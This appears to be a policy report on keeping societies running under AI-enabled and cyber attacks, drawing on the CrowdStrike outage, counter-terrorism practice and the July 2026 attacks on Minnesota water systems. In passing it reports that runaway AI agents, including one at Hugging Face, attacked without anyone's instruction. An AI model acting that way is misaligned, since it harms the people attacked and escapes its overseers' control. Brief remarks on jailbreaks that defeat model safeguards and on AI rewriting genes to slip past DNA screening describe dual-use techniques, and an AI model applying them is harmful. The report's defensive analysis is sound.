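If a hospital's network is segmented, someone who breaks into the reception desk's computer cannot reach the computers in the operating theatre. Staff can also cut off the infected part during an attack, though water and power companies need to do this with particular care.

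Redundancy means keeping a spare for whatever fails. It works well against worn-out parts, but an identical spare has the same flaws, so an attack that disables the first machine will usually disable the second. Diversity deals with this by using different kinds of equipment or software.

Backups need to be offline because ransomware gangs look for connected ones and destroy those too. But a backup made after an intruder has entered the system can't be fully trusted. If an intruder got into a hospital's system in March and the hospital noticed in September, the last copy it can fully trust is six months old. Segmentation and quick detection therefore make backups more useful, and a hospital that buys only backups may find that they contain the intruder's malware.

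### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, a security product from the US company CrowdStrike crashed the computers it was supposed to protect. The product watches for attacks from deep inside the operating system and receives frequent small updates about new attack methods. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of one type of update had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because every update accepted any value in the last field, so the software never had to check it. The 19 July update was the first to require that check. The software tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the update because it expected 21 values.

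The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The damage was disproportionately large because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that airlines grounded flights, broadcasters went off air, and people could not reach banks or health care. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, a study that measured hospitals' internet services from outside, found disruptions at 759 US hospitals. More than half of the affected services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, so the hospital count is a poor measure of harm to patients.

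Recovery was slow because technicians had to repair each computer by hand unless they could automate the job, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. About 99% of the Windows machines were back online by 29 July. Machines running Linux or macOS do not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*.

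An organisation with a mixture of systems would have kept some of them. The benefit is easy to misjudge, though. Suppose any security product has a 1% chance each year of crashing every machine it runs on:

| | Chance of losing every machine | Chance of losing exactly half | Average share lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product everywhere | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Two unrelated products, half the machines each | 0.01% | 1.98% | 1% |

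Diversity leaves the average loss unchanged but makes a total loss a hundred times less likely. This is well worth having for a hospital that can manage with half its computers but not with none, although the hospital then has to buy, learn and update two products. Diversity helps less against theft than against a total shutdown, because an attacker who needs only one way in can search both products for flaws.

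CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates in stages, beginning with a small group of machines. If the first stage had contained 1% of the affected machines, and engineers had noticed the crashes before starting the second, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staging does leave machines in the later groups waiting longer for protection. Some delay seems worth accepting, since an hour or two would probably have been enough to notice the crashes in this case.

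Organisations that build on the same few AI models take a similar risk. A bad model update, or one trick that gets past a popular model's safeguards, could affect all of them on the same day.

### Institutions for sharing bad news

Cyber defenders also learn from attacks on others. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's self-copying program, disabled a large part of the early internet, and DARPA responded by funding an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University that victims could call. Most countries now have a national team. Sector information-sharing centres let competitors, such as banks, warn one another in confidence. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time, often 90 days, for a repair before publishing. Incident-reporting laws require victims to report attacks even if they would rather keep quiet. The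 EU's NIS2 directive, for example, gives operators of essential services 24 hours to send a first warning of a serious incident.

Each of these has an AI counterpart, but most are new or incomplete. Carnegie Mellon opened a response team for AI security incidents in 2023. The EU's cybersecurity agency launched an expert group on AI in 2020, but the group is inactive, according to *When Robots Go Phishing*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank. In 2025, several leading developers agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum does not include the organisations that might be attacked with their models, such as water companies.

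AI also makes the warnings that the centres share go out of date faster. A typical warning contains the fingerprint of a malicious file, but GMF describes malware that uses generative AI to keep rewriting itself so that its fingerprint no longer matches. Warnings about behaviour, such as an account testing dozens of permissions in seconds, should stay useful for longer.

Vulnerability disclosure transfers least well to AI. When a browser has a flaw, the one company that makes it can fix the flaw and send the fix to every copy. A jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards, may work on several companies' models, and a filter that blocks one wording may miss the next. If people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot update their copies. Publishing the jailbreak after 90 days, as security researchers often do with software flaws, could then help attackers without making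 anyone safer.

Incident reporting transfers better, because an honest account is useful even if nobody has a fix. The reports from Hugging Face and AISI on last summer's runaway agents are good examples. In 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. That deadline is too slow to stop an attack that takes three hours, but the reports can help others prepare for the next one. However, developers can't report what a criminal does with a downloaded model on a private computer, because nobody sees it.

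### A minister's voice on the telephone

The six functions can also help with harms that involve no break-in. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. In a more ambitious attack, an AI system using a clone of the education minister's voice could phone 300 head teachers one morning, order them to close their schools because the water is contaminated, and answer their questions.

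| Function | What the government could do | Why it is harder than in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Make one official responsible for answering forged messages, with authority to speak at once | Police, telephone regulators, ministries and the cyber agency each have part of the job |
| Identify | List the orders that people would obey on the strength of a voice | Nobody keeps an inventory of whom people trust |
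| Protect | Tell schools to ignore any closure order until they have rung back on a published number | A frightened head may skip the call |
| Detect | Give schools one place to report odd calls; ask telephone companies to look for bursts | Each call looks ordinary, and those who believed it have nothing to report |
| Respond | Publish a denial on the ministry's usual channel; block the source of the calls | Some people hear the order but never the denial |
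| Recover | Reopen the schools and explain what happened | Heads may distrust the next genuine warning |

Ringing back is the most promising measure here because it works however good the imitation is, without anyone having to recognise a fake, just as a hospital with paper records need not recognise an attack. But it requires enough capacity to take the calls. If all 300 heads ring a ministry with five lines and each call takes two minutes, the last waits two hours. Most would get an answer faster from a notice on a website that schools already know.

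The first row of the table poses a difficulty. As GMF notes, Western cyber agencies have traditionally dealt with technical attacks and left disinformation to others, and officials still disagree about whether disinformation counts as a cyber threat. As a result, no one may take responsibility for handling a forged call from a minister.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People and institutions cannot be patched like software. A patch works the same way on a million phones and stays installed, whereas training affects each person differently and people forget it. Trials are needed to find out whether training helps much at all. Institutions change even more slowly. A small firm may be able to add a second signature to large payments in an afternoon, but a ministry might need a new law.

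Cyber defence also relies on ownership. The hospital owns its network, so its staff may read the logs, lock accounts and disconnect a ward. No one has that authority over a society, and in a democracy no one should. A government that monitored every call for cloned voices, or cut off a town to stop a rumour, would be treating its citizens as a security team treats its computers. The measures that carry over best are therefore those that people can use themselves, such as ringing a caller back.

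Detection is harder too. A break-in usually leaves records, even if nobody reads them for months, but a voter who stays at home because of a forged call leaves no record of the reason and may never learn that the call was forged. Slow harms are even harder to detect, because they may not happen on any particular day.

Finally, there may be no earlier state to restore. A ministry cannot restore public confidence the way technicians restore files from a backup, and an election in which people voted under false beliefs is already over. Warnings can further damage trust, because each campaign that teaches people to doubt a voice on the telephone also makes them a little slower to obey a real evacuation order. Of NIST's four goals, recovery suits such harms least, and a government would do better to put its effort into preparing and adapting.

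### Estonia's six policies

Estonia has tried to apply these ideas to a whole country. In 2007 it suffered 22 days of cyberattacks, which it blamed on Russia, and it has since moved most public services online. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, June 2026) sets out six policies for a state that expects more attacks than it can stop. The policies aim to make attacks "non-decisive", so that an incident does not become a crisis.

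The first policy is to define in law a minimum viable state, meaning the few functions a country cannot lose for even an hour. Examples include population registers, emergency lines, the control of electricity and water, and settlement between banks. Tax collection and customs go in a second tier, which can run badly for hours or days, and most businesses go in a third. A service belongs in the top tier only if there is no acceptable way to run it in a reduced form, however much politicians care about it. The state must also know what each top-tier function depends on and practise the fallback. This policy applies segmentation and redundancy on a national scale. Limiting the top tier matters most, because every ministry will want its own services included.

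The second policy concerns what Raieste and colleagues call the national trust backbone, the shared services for identity, signatures, official records and data exchange that let people check whether a document or an order is genuine. They admit that concentrating trust in this way creates an attractive target, and they propose spending heavily on these services and keeping several independent versions running. In 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in the chip, and the country kept working because people had other ways to prove who they were. This is good evidence for maintaining independent alternatives, although the suspension was a precaution and Estonia did not have to act under pressure from an attacker.

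Under the third policy, every regulated organisation must meet a minimum standard, and independent auditors check the most important systems. A regulator could suspend an unsafe system or make its operator switch to the fallback, as an aviation authority can ground aircraft. The fourth policy gives defenders advance legal authority to act within hours, and courts review their actions afterwards. AI could act within fixed rules to contain minor incidents without waiting for a person. This would partly address the NCSC's concern that defenders must supervise their AI agents, but only if someone can tell in advance which incidents are minor.

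The fifth policy is to plan the cyber workforce as a single national body that includes professionals, reservists and schoolchildren. Schoolchildren would learn to check which channel a message came through before believing it. The sixth is to tell the public the truth quickly. Public bodies and essential operators would have to disclose a serious incident within 24 hours, and each ministry would publicise one official channel and rehearse using it before elections. Taiwan's ministries already aim to answer a rumour within about an hour. Together, these two policies come closest to defending against the cloned minister.

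Much of this remains a proposal. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* page presents the document as a white paper and a contribution to debate, so it does not bind the government. Its lead author works for Nortal, a technology company that sells to governments and could gain from some of the spending. The white paper argues that its six policies would make attacks cost more than they are worth, but it does not measure what attackers spend or how much any of the policies changes that. The backbone may also be much easier to build in Estonia, which has about 1.3 million people and near-universal digital identity, than in a large federal state.

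Estonia keeps backup copies of its essential data in Luxembourg, but it is still building the means to run services from abroad after an invasion, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (2026). Ukraine's experience is encouraging, because it moved important government databases to servers abroad in 2022 and its government kept functioning when Russia attacked data storage sites in the country.

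The Government Office of Estonia's *Cyber threats* assessment credits protective measures with keeping constant attacks from having a major impact so far. The measures may have worked, but attackers may also have held back. The same assessment rates a successful attack with serious national effects as likely within two years.

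## What can be borrowed from counter-terrorism?

An attacker who holds back this year may be looking for a better target for next year. Counter-terrorism officials have dealt with such opponents for decades, and economists have studied how terrorists react to new defences since the 1970s. Much of what both groups have learned applies to anyone who chooses targets, including criminals and hostile states using AI.

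### The four strands of CONTEST

Britain has organised its counter-terrorism work under the same four headings since 2003. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST) 2023* (2023) uses Prevent and Pursue to reduce the threat, Protect to reduce vulnerability, and Prepare to reduce the impact of attacks that happen anyway. This division is close to Bernardi's avoidance, defence and remedy, except that CONTEST gives much more attention to finding the attackers.

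Prevent tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. A teacher or doctor can refer someone they are worried about. The police then assess the risk, and a local panel may offer support. The nearest AI equivalent would be a developer that notices a chatbot user planning violence and directs the user towards help. The developer might see things that no teacher would, but it knows far less about the person. Prevent has no equivalent for an AI agent that attacks without anyone's instruction, as happened at Hugging Face.

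Pursue means detecting, investigating and disrupting plots. By the Home Office's count, MI5 and the police disrupted 39 late-stage plots between March 2017 and July 2023. Against AI-enabled attacks, the same work would include closing accounts, seizing servers and prosecuting those responsible. Pursue depends on attackers leaving traces, and people who act alone leave fewer than organised groups do. AI could make the work harder, because someone who gets technical advice from a model does not need to contact an expert whom the police may be watching. If the model runs on a private computer, there is also no account to close.

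Protect covers venues, transport, infrastructure, borders and dangerous materials. It would include taking a pump controller off the internet or having a laboratory supplier check its customers. Prepare covers rehearsals, specialist teams and care for victims. The Home Office applies the same principles to terrorism as to any other major incident, so Prepare is the easiest strand to borrow.

Protect and Prepare are more dependable than Prevent and Pursue when the attacker may be anonymous, abroad or a piece of software. Prevent and Pursue require the authorities to find a person, while Protect and Prepare work even if the authorities do not know who the attacker is.

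### What terrorists have done with AI

In 2023 the Home Office expected terrorists to use AI for propaganda and instructional material, and to plan and commit attacks. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, described attempts to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets. The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* reports that he called it reckless, in the same speech, to ignore AI's potential for harm. A year later, he raised the more specific possibility that extremists could use AI to develop biological weapons, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* (2026).

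Before Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, he had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion that encouraged him. US investigators say the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025 had asked an AI chat program about explosives. It is hard to tell whether AI made a difference in either case, since people found encouragement and bomb-making instructions online long before chatbots existed.

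There is little public evidence that AI has let terrorists carry out attacks they could not have managed before. Most attacks in Britain do not need AI. According to the Home Office, attackers used bladed or blunt weapons in almost 80% of those between 2018 and 2023. But the public record is a poor guide to the most serious danger, because agencies keep many disrupted plots secret and a group that used AI to research a biological weapon might leave no public sign until it was ready to attack.

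### Ranking two targets

Officials who must decide what to protect first often use a simple formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the likelihood of an attempt, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Here is the calculation for two targets, with invented numbers:

| Target | Attempts expected per year | Chance of success | Damage if successful | Risk per year |
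|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment centre | 0.10 | 50% | £600 million | £30 million |
| Waterworks | 0.02 | 80% | £300 million | £4.8 million |

The payment centre ranks first by a wide margin. Suppose the government spends enough there to cut an attacker's chance of success from 50% to 10%. The payment centre's risk falls to £6 million, and the total for both targets falls from £34.8 million to £10.8 million, an apparent saving of £24 million a year.

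An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible can do this calculation too. An attempt on the payment centre used to cause £300 million of damage on average, against £240 million for the waterworks, but now causes only £60 million. If every attacker switches to the waterworks, it faces 0.12 attempts a year and the total risk is £28.8 million, which wipes out three-quarters of the apparent saving.

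The formula goes wrong because it treats threat, vulnerability and consequence as separate, when the attacker's choices connect them. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) identified problems of this kind in methods that the US Department of Homeland Security was using to protect infrastructure. Averaging vulnerability over time causes a similar problem. If a pump controller is reachable from the internet on half the days in a year, and an attack on those days always works, its average vulnerability is 50%, but an attacker who checks first will succeed every time.

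Supporters of the formula say it is a useful first indicator of risk, and argue that experts can estimate the probability of an attack much as they estimate that of an engineering failure. In reply, Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that even well-calibrated experts can give bad advice, because the attacker may learn something they don't know. In their example, a defender must protect two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000.

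On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should put everything there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether the attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, with a 30% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- protecting only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- protecting both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

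Splitting the budget is now better. If the attacker's research reveals very little, protecting only B is still better. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can discover, and the formula leaves this out. Brown and Cox recommend considering the range of plausible attack probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad.

AI makes this objection more important because it lets attackers research targets with much less effort. An AI agent that can probe thousands of organisations in an afternoon will find the ones where an attack would work. The formula is still reasonable for accidents and for making officials write down their assumptions. A government that uses it to rank targets should recalculate the threat after each decision about what to protect.

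### When the attacker moves elsewhere

Substitution occurs when attackers switch to another target or method after the first is protected. The best-known evidence comes from airports. In January 1973 the United States began screening all airline passengers, and hijackings fell sharply. William Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* linked fewer hijackings to a higher chance of capture and longer sentences, which made the policy look like a clear success.

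In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined whether policies against one kind of terrorist attack affected the number of other kinds. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988, divided by type. In their statistical model, the count for each type could depend on past counts of the others, and they tested for lasting changes after each of six policies began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Fortifying US embassies reduced sieges but led to more assassinations in the long run, presumably because diplomats still had to go outside.

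CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports a systematic review that pooled five studies of airport security. The review found about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, but the combined effect was not statistically significant. This resembles the one-for-one substitution that the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* attributes to Enders's work. However, four of the five studies covered the same two decades, and several used versions of the same list of incidents, so their findings are far from independent. Counting incidents also gives a kidnapping the same weight as a hijacked airliner.

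Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a rational choice model*, separated hijackers by motive and found that screening deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. Many hijackers of that period wanted ransom money or a flight to Cuba. If these hijackers accounted for most of the fall in hijackings, other people may have carried out the later kidnappings and assassinations, and the apparent substitution may partly be coincidence. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, followed groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. They found both displacement to other attacks and "diffusion of benefits", in which attacks that the detectors were not meant to stop also fell.

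Even complete substitution can save lives if the attacker's second choice is less deadly. The Home Office attributes terrorists' use of knives and vehicles in Britain partly to controls on firearms and bomb-making chemicals. Between January 2005 and July 2023, six attacks with explosives killed 74 people in the UK, while 12 attacks with only bladed or blunt weapons killed nine. Two of the six bombings caused all 74 deaths, so the average per attack is unstable. Vehicle attacks can also kill many people, as in Nice in 2016, when a lorry driver killed 86, but few police officers would want a return to bombings.

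A government that protects one sector at a time should therefore expect some attackers to move to another, and should count attacks on both sectors when it judges the programme. If banks become harder to rob online, the same criminals may turn to hospitals. *The Challenge of Terrorism* (Sandler, Arce and Enders, 2008) warns of the same movement between countries, from well-guarded capitals to less protected targets abroad. AI probably makes switching easier, because a model can now supply much of what a gang that has only attacked banks would need to learn about hospital systems.

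Some measures protect many targets at once, so they don't push attackers from one target to another. Arresting a gang protects every target it might have chosen. Fixing a flaw in widely used software protects both banks and hospitals, if they install the fix.

### Is the protection worth its cost?

Terrorism kills fewer people than spending on counter-terrorism might suggest. Sandler and colleagues estimated that international attacks kill an average of 420 people a year worldwide, compared with more than 30,000 killed on American roads. They calculated that extra defensive measures cost far more than the losses prevented, even under assumptions that favoured the spending.

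Stewart and Mueller, an engineer and a political scientist, have applied a cost-benefit test to individual security measures. The benefit of a measure is the yearly probability of an attack, multiplied by the loss it would cause and by the share of that risk the measure removes. Because nobody knows the probability, it is often more useful to ask how high it would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

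break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (loss from an attack × share of risk removed)

Suppose a water company could spend £2 million a year to halve the risk of an attack that would cost £300 million. The break-even probability is 2 ÷ (300 × 0.5), or about 1.3% a year. The spending is worthwhile if the company would otherwise expect such an attack more than once in 75 years. Managers can debate whether the risk is that high more usefully than whether an attack is "possible".

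Mueller and Stewart also applied the test to the whole increase in US homeland security spending after 2001, about $75 billion a year. They calculated that the measures would have had to stop more than four attacks a day on the scale of the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010 to justify their cost. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* quotes an essay in which they estimate that deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold before the risk approached the level that regulators usually consider unacceptable.

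The test has weaknesses. It treats the probability of an attack as given, but Brown and Cox show that it depends on the defence. If the water company's spending diverts the attacker to another company, the first company benefits but the country may not. Security spending may also be why there are so few attacks, and Sandler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe how many would have happened without it.

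The more serious difficulty is estimating the probability of very rare, very large attacks. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an engineered epidemic costing £1 trillion is an expected loss of £1 billion a year, more than many smaller attacks put together. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to £10 million. Past attacks are not enough to establish which probability is closer to the truth, particularly if AI is changing what attackers can do. Stewart and Mueller's later work replaces single estimates with ranges, which represent the uncertainty more honestly but do not reduce it. The test works best for ordinary protective measures against attacks of a familiar size. For catastrophic attacks, it mostly shows how much the result depends on an unknown probability.

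### Venues, chemicals and fingerprints

Besides state-backed terrorism insurance, Britain has three counter-terrorism tools that governments could adapt to AI-enabled threats.

The first measure to borrow is a legal duty to prepare, like the one in the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025. The Act is known as Martyn's Law, after Martyn Hett, one of the 22 people killed in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Venues that expect between 200 and 799 people at once must have plans to evacuate them, bring them inside, lock the doors and tell them what is happening. Venues that expect 800 or more must also take steps to make an attack harder to carry out and less harmful. Owners have at least two years to get ready, so it is too early to know whether the law reduces harm.

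The duty is a useful model because it grows with the number of people at risk and does not require a village hall to predict who might attack it. A similar law could require every water company to have a plan for running its pumps by hand, and large ones to isolate their controllers as well. Thresholds leave a gap, though, because an attacker can choose a venue with 190 people in it or the queue outside a larger one. Small water companies may also be the ones that most need better controllers.

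Controls on dangerous materials are the second tool. British law requires members of the public to have a licence for certain chemicals that can be made into explosives, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. The Home Office says such reports have led to arrests and prosecutions, but gives no numbers. These controls matter more as AI spreads, because someone who can easily copy instructions still has to obtain the chemicals.

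The equivalent in biology is the companies that make DNA to order. Many of them compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. Britain published voluntary guidance on this screening in 2024. One careless supplier can undo the work of the others, because a rejected customer can order elsewhere. AI can also weaken the screening. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI design tools could rewrite the genes for dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. Software makers then improved their products, which caught about 97% of the rewritten versions most likely to work. Screening companies will have to keep updating their software as the design tools improve.

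The third is a shared database of extremist material. When a member of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's "hash", a short digital fingerprint, to a common list. Other companies can then recognise copies without exchanging the video. After a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first day, including 1.2 million blocked at upload. The other 300,000 got onto the site, partly because users kept editing the video to change its fingerprint.

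Propagandists can use generative AI to evade fingerprinting, much as malware does by rewriting itself. The shared fingerprint database remains useful for footage of real attacks, which people copy because it is real. But if one company wrongly lists a journalist's report, the report may disappear from several sites. AI developers could share descriptions of suspicious behaviour in a similar way, but a wrongly listed user could then lose access to several services.

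### Sixty people in sixty million

Prevent and Pursue would be much easier if a computer could pick out future attackers from their messages or chatbot conversations. Suppose a country of 60 million people contains 60 who are planning an attack, and a test flags 99% of them and clears 99% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 60 planners | about 59 | about 1 |
| 59,999,940 others | about 600,000 | about 59.4 million |

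Only about one in 10,000 of the flagged people is planning an attack. The test seems accurate, but there are so many innocent people that the ones it wrongly flags far outnumber the real attackers. In 2023, British counter-terrorism police had around 800 investigations under way at any one time. Checking everyone flagged would require 750 times as many. Even a test that is 99.99% accurate would give 6,000 false alarms, still several times as many as the police can investigate.

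A second test, applied only to those already flagged, would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Another 99% test would then cut the false alarms from 600,000 to about 6,000, and a third would cut them to about 60. In practice the mistakes are related. A student writing about terrorism, or a novelist researching a plot, is likely to be flagged by all three tests for the same reason.

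Searches work better when they start with a smaller group. The Home Office counted more than 13,000 reports from the public to counter-terrorism police in 2022/23, and nearly 2,000 of them, about one in seven, provided useful intelligence. "Useful intelligence" is an easier standard than "planning an attack", so the comparison makes public reports look more accurate than they are. But someone who has seen a neighbour do something odd still has much better information than a scan of the whole population would provide. An AI developer that searches every user's conversations has the same problem as a scan of 60 million people. Its staff would do better to look closely at a few specific behaviours, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards on weapons questions, and to have a person read the conversation before anyone calls the police.

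### The argument over Prevent

Prevent depends on people noticing such signs, and it is the most disputed part of CONTEST. Since 2015, schools, universities, health services and councils have had a legal duty to consider the risk of radicalisation. In the year to March 2022, panels took on 804 of 6,406 referrals (13%).

Rights organisations including Amnesty International and Liberty object that Prevent deals with people who have committed no crime, and often with lawful speech. They argue that the signs of radicalisation are too vague for a teacher to judge, that Muslims have faced an unfair share of the suspicion, and that pupils and patients stop speaking openly to people who might report them. The 87% of referrals that panels did not take on also support their case, because police can keep records of them.

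The government replies that Prevent protects vulnerable people, much as social services protect children from abuse. It says that support is voluntary, that a referral does not create a criminal record, and that the strategy applies to every ideology. William Shawcross, whose independent review was published in 2023, defended the programme and recommended that it focus more on ideology. Amnesty and Liberty had boycotted the review because they doubted his impartiality. The Home Office accepted all his recommendations and promised more published data and a new unit to check standards. It also points out that 89% of the people whose cases closed in the year to March 2022 left with no remaining radicalisation concerns.

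That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because there was no comparison group to show how many of those people would have lost interest without help. Consent is also not entirely free, because the police monitor cases that the voluntary scheme cannot manage. However, the low rate of adoption does not show that the referrals were unreasonable, just as a doctor who sends ten patients for a cancer test and finds one tumour was not wrong to test the other nine. The comparison holds only if a referral does little harm to people who are later cleared, so it matters a great deal how long the police keep the records.

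Prevent also misses people. The teenager who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport in 2024 had been referred to Prevent three times, and officials had closed his case each time. An official review later found that they had given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology. That finding is in tension with Shawcross's advice to concentrate on ideology. A chatbot company looking for users with recognisable extremist views could make the same mistake.

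## How can governments keep electricity and water running?

Police and AI developers won't stop every attacker, so essential services have to keep working during an attack. Electricity and water come first because almost everything else depends on them. They also depend on each other, since water companies need power for their pumps and many power stations need water for cooling. Attackers disrupted electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and water in Minnesota in July 2026, and both times staff restored or maintained the supply largely by hand.

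### The computers behind the pumps

Engineers control a water plant in layers. In the lowest layer, small, sturdy computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read sensors and operate machines. A PLC might start a pump when the water in a tower drops below four metres and stop it when the water reaches six. Above the PLCs, a supervisory system known as SCADA gathers readings from every site and lets operators in a control room change settings, such as the level at which the pump starts. Grid operators use much the same arrangement, with circuit breakers in place of pumps.

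Staff have far less time to respond to an attack on a grid than to one on a water system. A water tower may hold many hours' supply, but a grid stores little electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Automatic relays disconnect equipment within a fraction of a second if the current, voltage or frequency becomes dangerous. An intruder who opens the breakers at a substation blacks out a district at once, while one who stops a water pump doesn't cut off the supply until the tower drains.

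An intruder can also cause lasting damage. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrecked a large diesel generator using only electronic commands. They repeatedly disconnected it from the grid, let it drift out of step, and reconnected it, which abruptly forced it back into step each time.

Patching this equipment is hard, partly because owners have to shut down a pump to do it. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that some of the equipment is also decades old, and that the manufacturer has to certify each fix. Sometimes no fix exists. Many controllers also carry out any command that reaches them, because their designers assumed that only the plant's own staff could send one. An owner who installs every patch may therefore still be exposed.

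### The attack on Minnesota's water

Attackers hit the operational technology of more than 30 Minnesota community water systems on 26 and 27 July 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the pump at the treatment plant stopped. Staff took the plant offline, asked residents to save water and drew on a storage tank. Within a couple of hours they had the water flowing again under manual control. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) credits a water tower with saving Braham. Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and operated manually. Maple Plain declared a local emergency but maintained its service.

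Other states had similar attacks. In July, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in at least 12 states, according to CISA figures reported in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. They most often got in through a controller connected directly to a mobile modem. CISA reported no significant disruption, which is fair for the country as a whole, although Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed.

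US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Four days before the attack began, CISA (2026) had updated a warning about Iran-linked attacks on this type of equipment. Four days is little time for a town with one or two water operators to act on a warning, if its operators saw it.

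Nobody has publicly shown that the attackers used AI, and they would not have needed it. They attacked devices that were on the open internet with no extra protection, some of which still had the factory password. In August, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported a federal warning that unidentified attackers were preparing AI-written scripts to use against Siemens controllers in the United States. The warning is evidence that attackers are building such tools, but not that anyone used them in Minnesota.

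The Braham case is encouraging because ordinary precautions worked in a real attack. But Braham is a small town that had to cope for only a few hours, and the attacker did not come back.

### Six steps towards isolation

On 28 July, the day after the Minnesota attack ended, CISA (2026) and its partners published a guide to disconnecting vital equipment from other networks and running it in isolation. The guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), has six steps. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists agencies from all five countries in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). Australia wants its operators to be ready to work in isolation for three months, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*.

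Imagine a water company that supplies 200,000 people with 40 million litres a day from one treatment works, 12 pumping stations and 4 reservoirs.

The first step is to identify the minimum set of systems needed to deliver the service. A water company would list its intake pumps, filters, chlorine dosing, main pumps and the computers that control them, but not billing, email or leak-detection software. Making such a list is hard. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) cites an audit in which only 7 of 22 US civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their connected equipment by September 2024.

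Next, the company identifies its critical customers and sets a target for supplying them. A hospital needs 1 million litres a day and a power station 3 million. The company also guarantees every resident 50 litres a day, which adds 10 million. The target is therefore 14 million litres a day, about a third of normal supply. If each main pump moves 8 million litres a day, the company needs only two of its five pumps in a crisis. But the hospital shares its pipes with everyone else, so the plan works only if households cut their use when asked.

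The third step is to group equipment by how critical it is and how secure its surroundings are. The company puts the chlorine dosing equipment and main pumps in one group, with the strictest controls. It puts the reservoir sensors in another because they send data over a public mobile network and stand in fields where anyone could reach them.

In the fourth step, staff map every connection to the vital systems. They find the office link and the engineers' remote logins, as expected, but also a modem that a pump supplier installed years ago for maintenance. The most awkward discovery is that operators log in to the control room through the office's password server, so cutting the office link would lock them out. Shared clocks, storage and backup systems can cause similar problems. For each connection, the company records who owns it, what passes through it and how long the plant can run without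 it.

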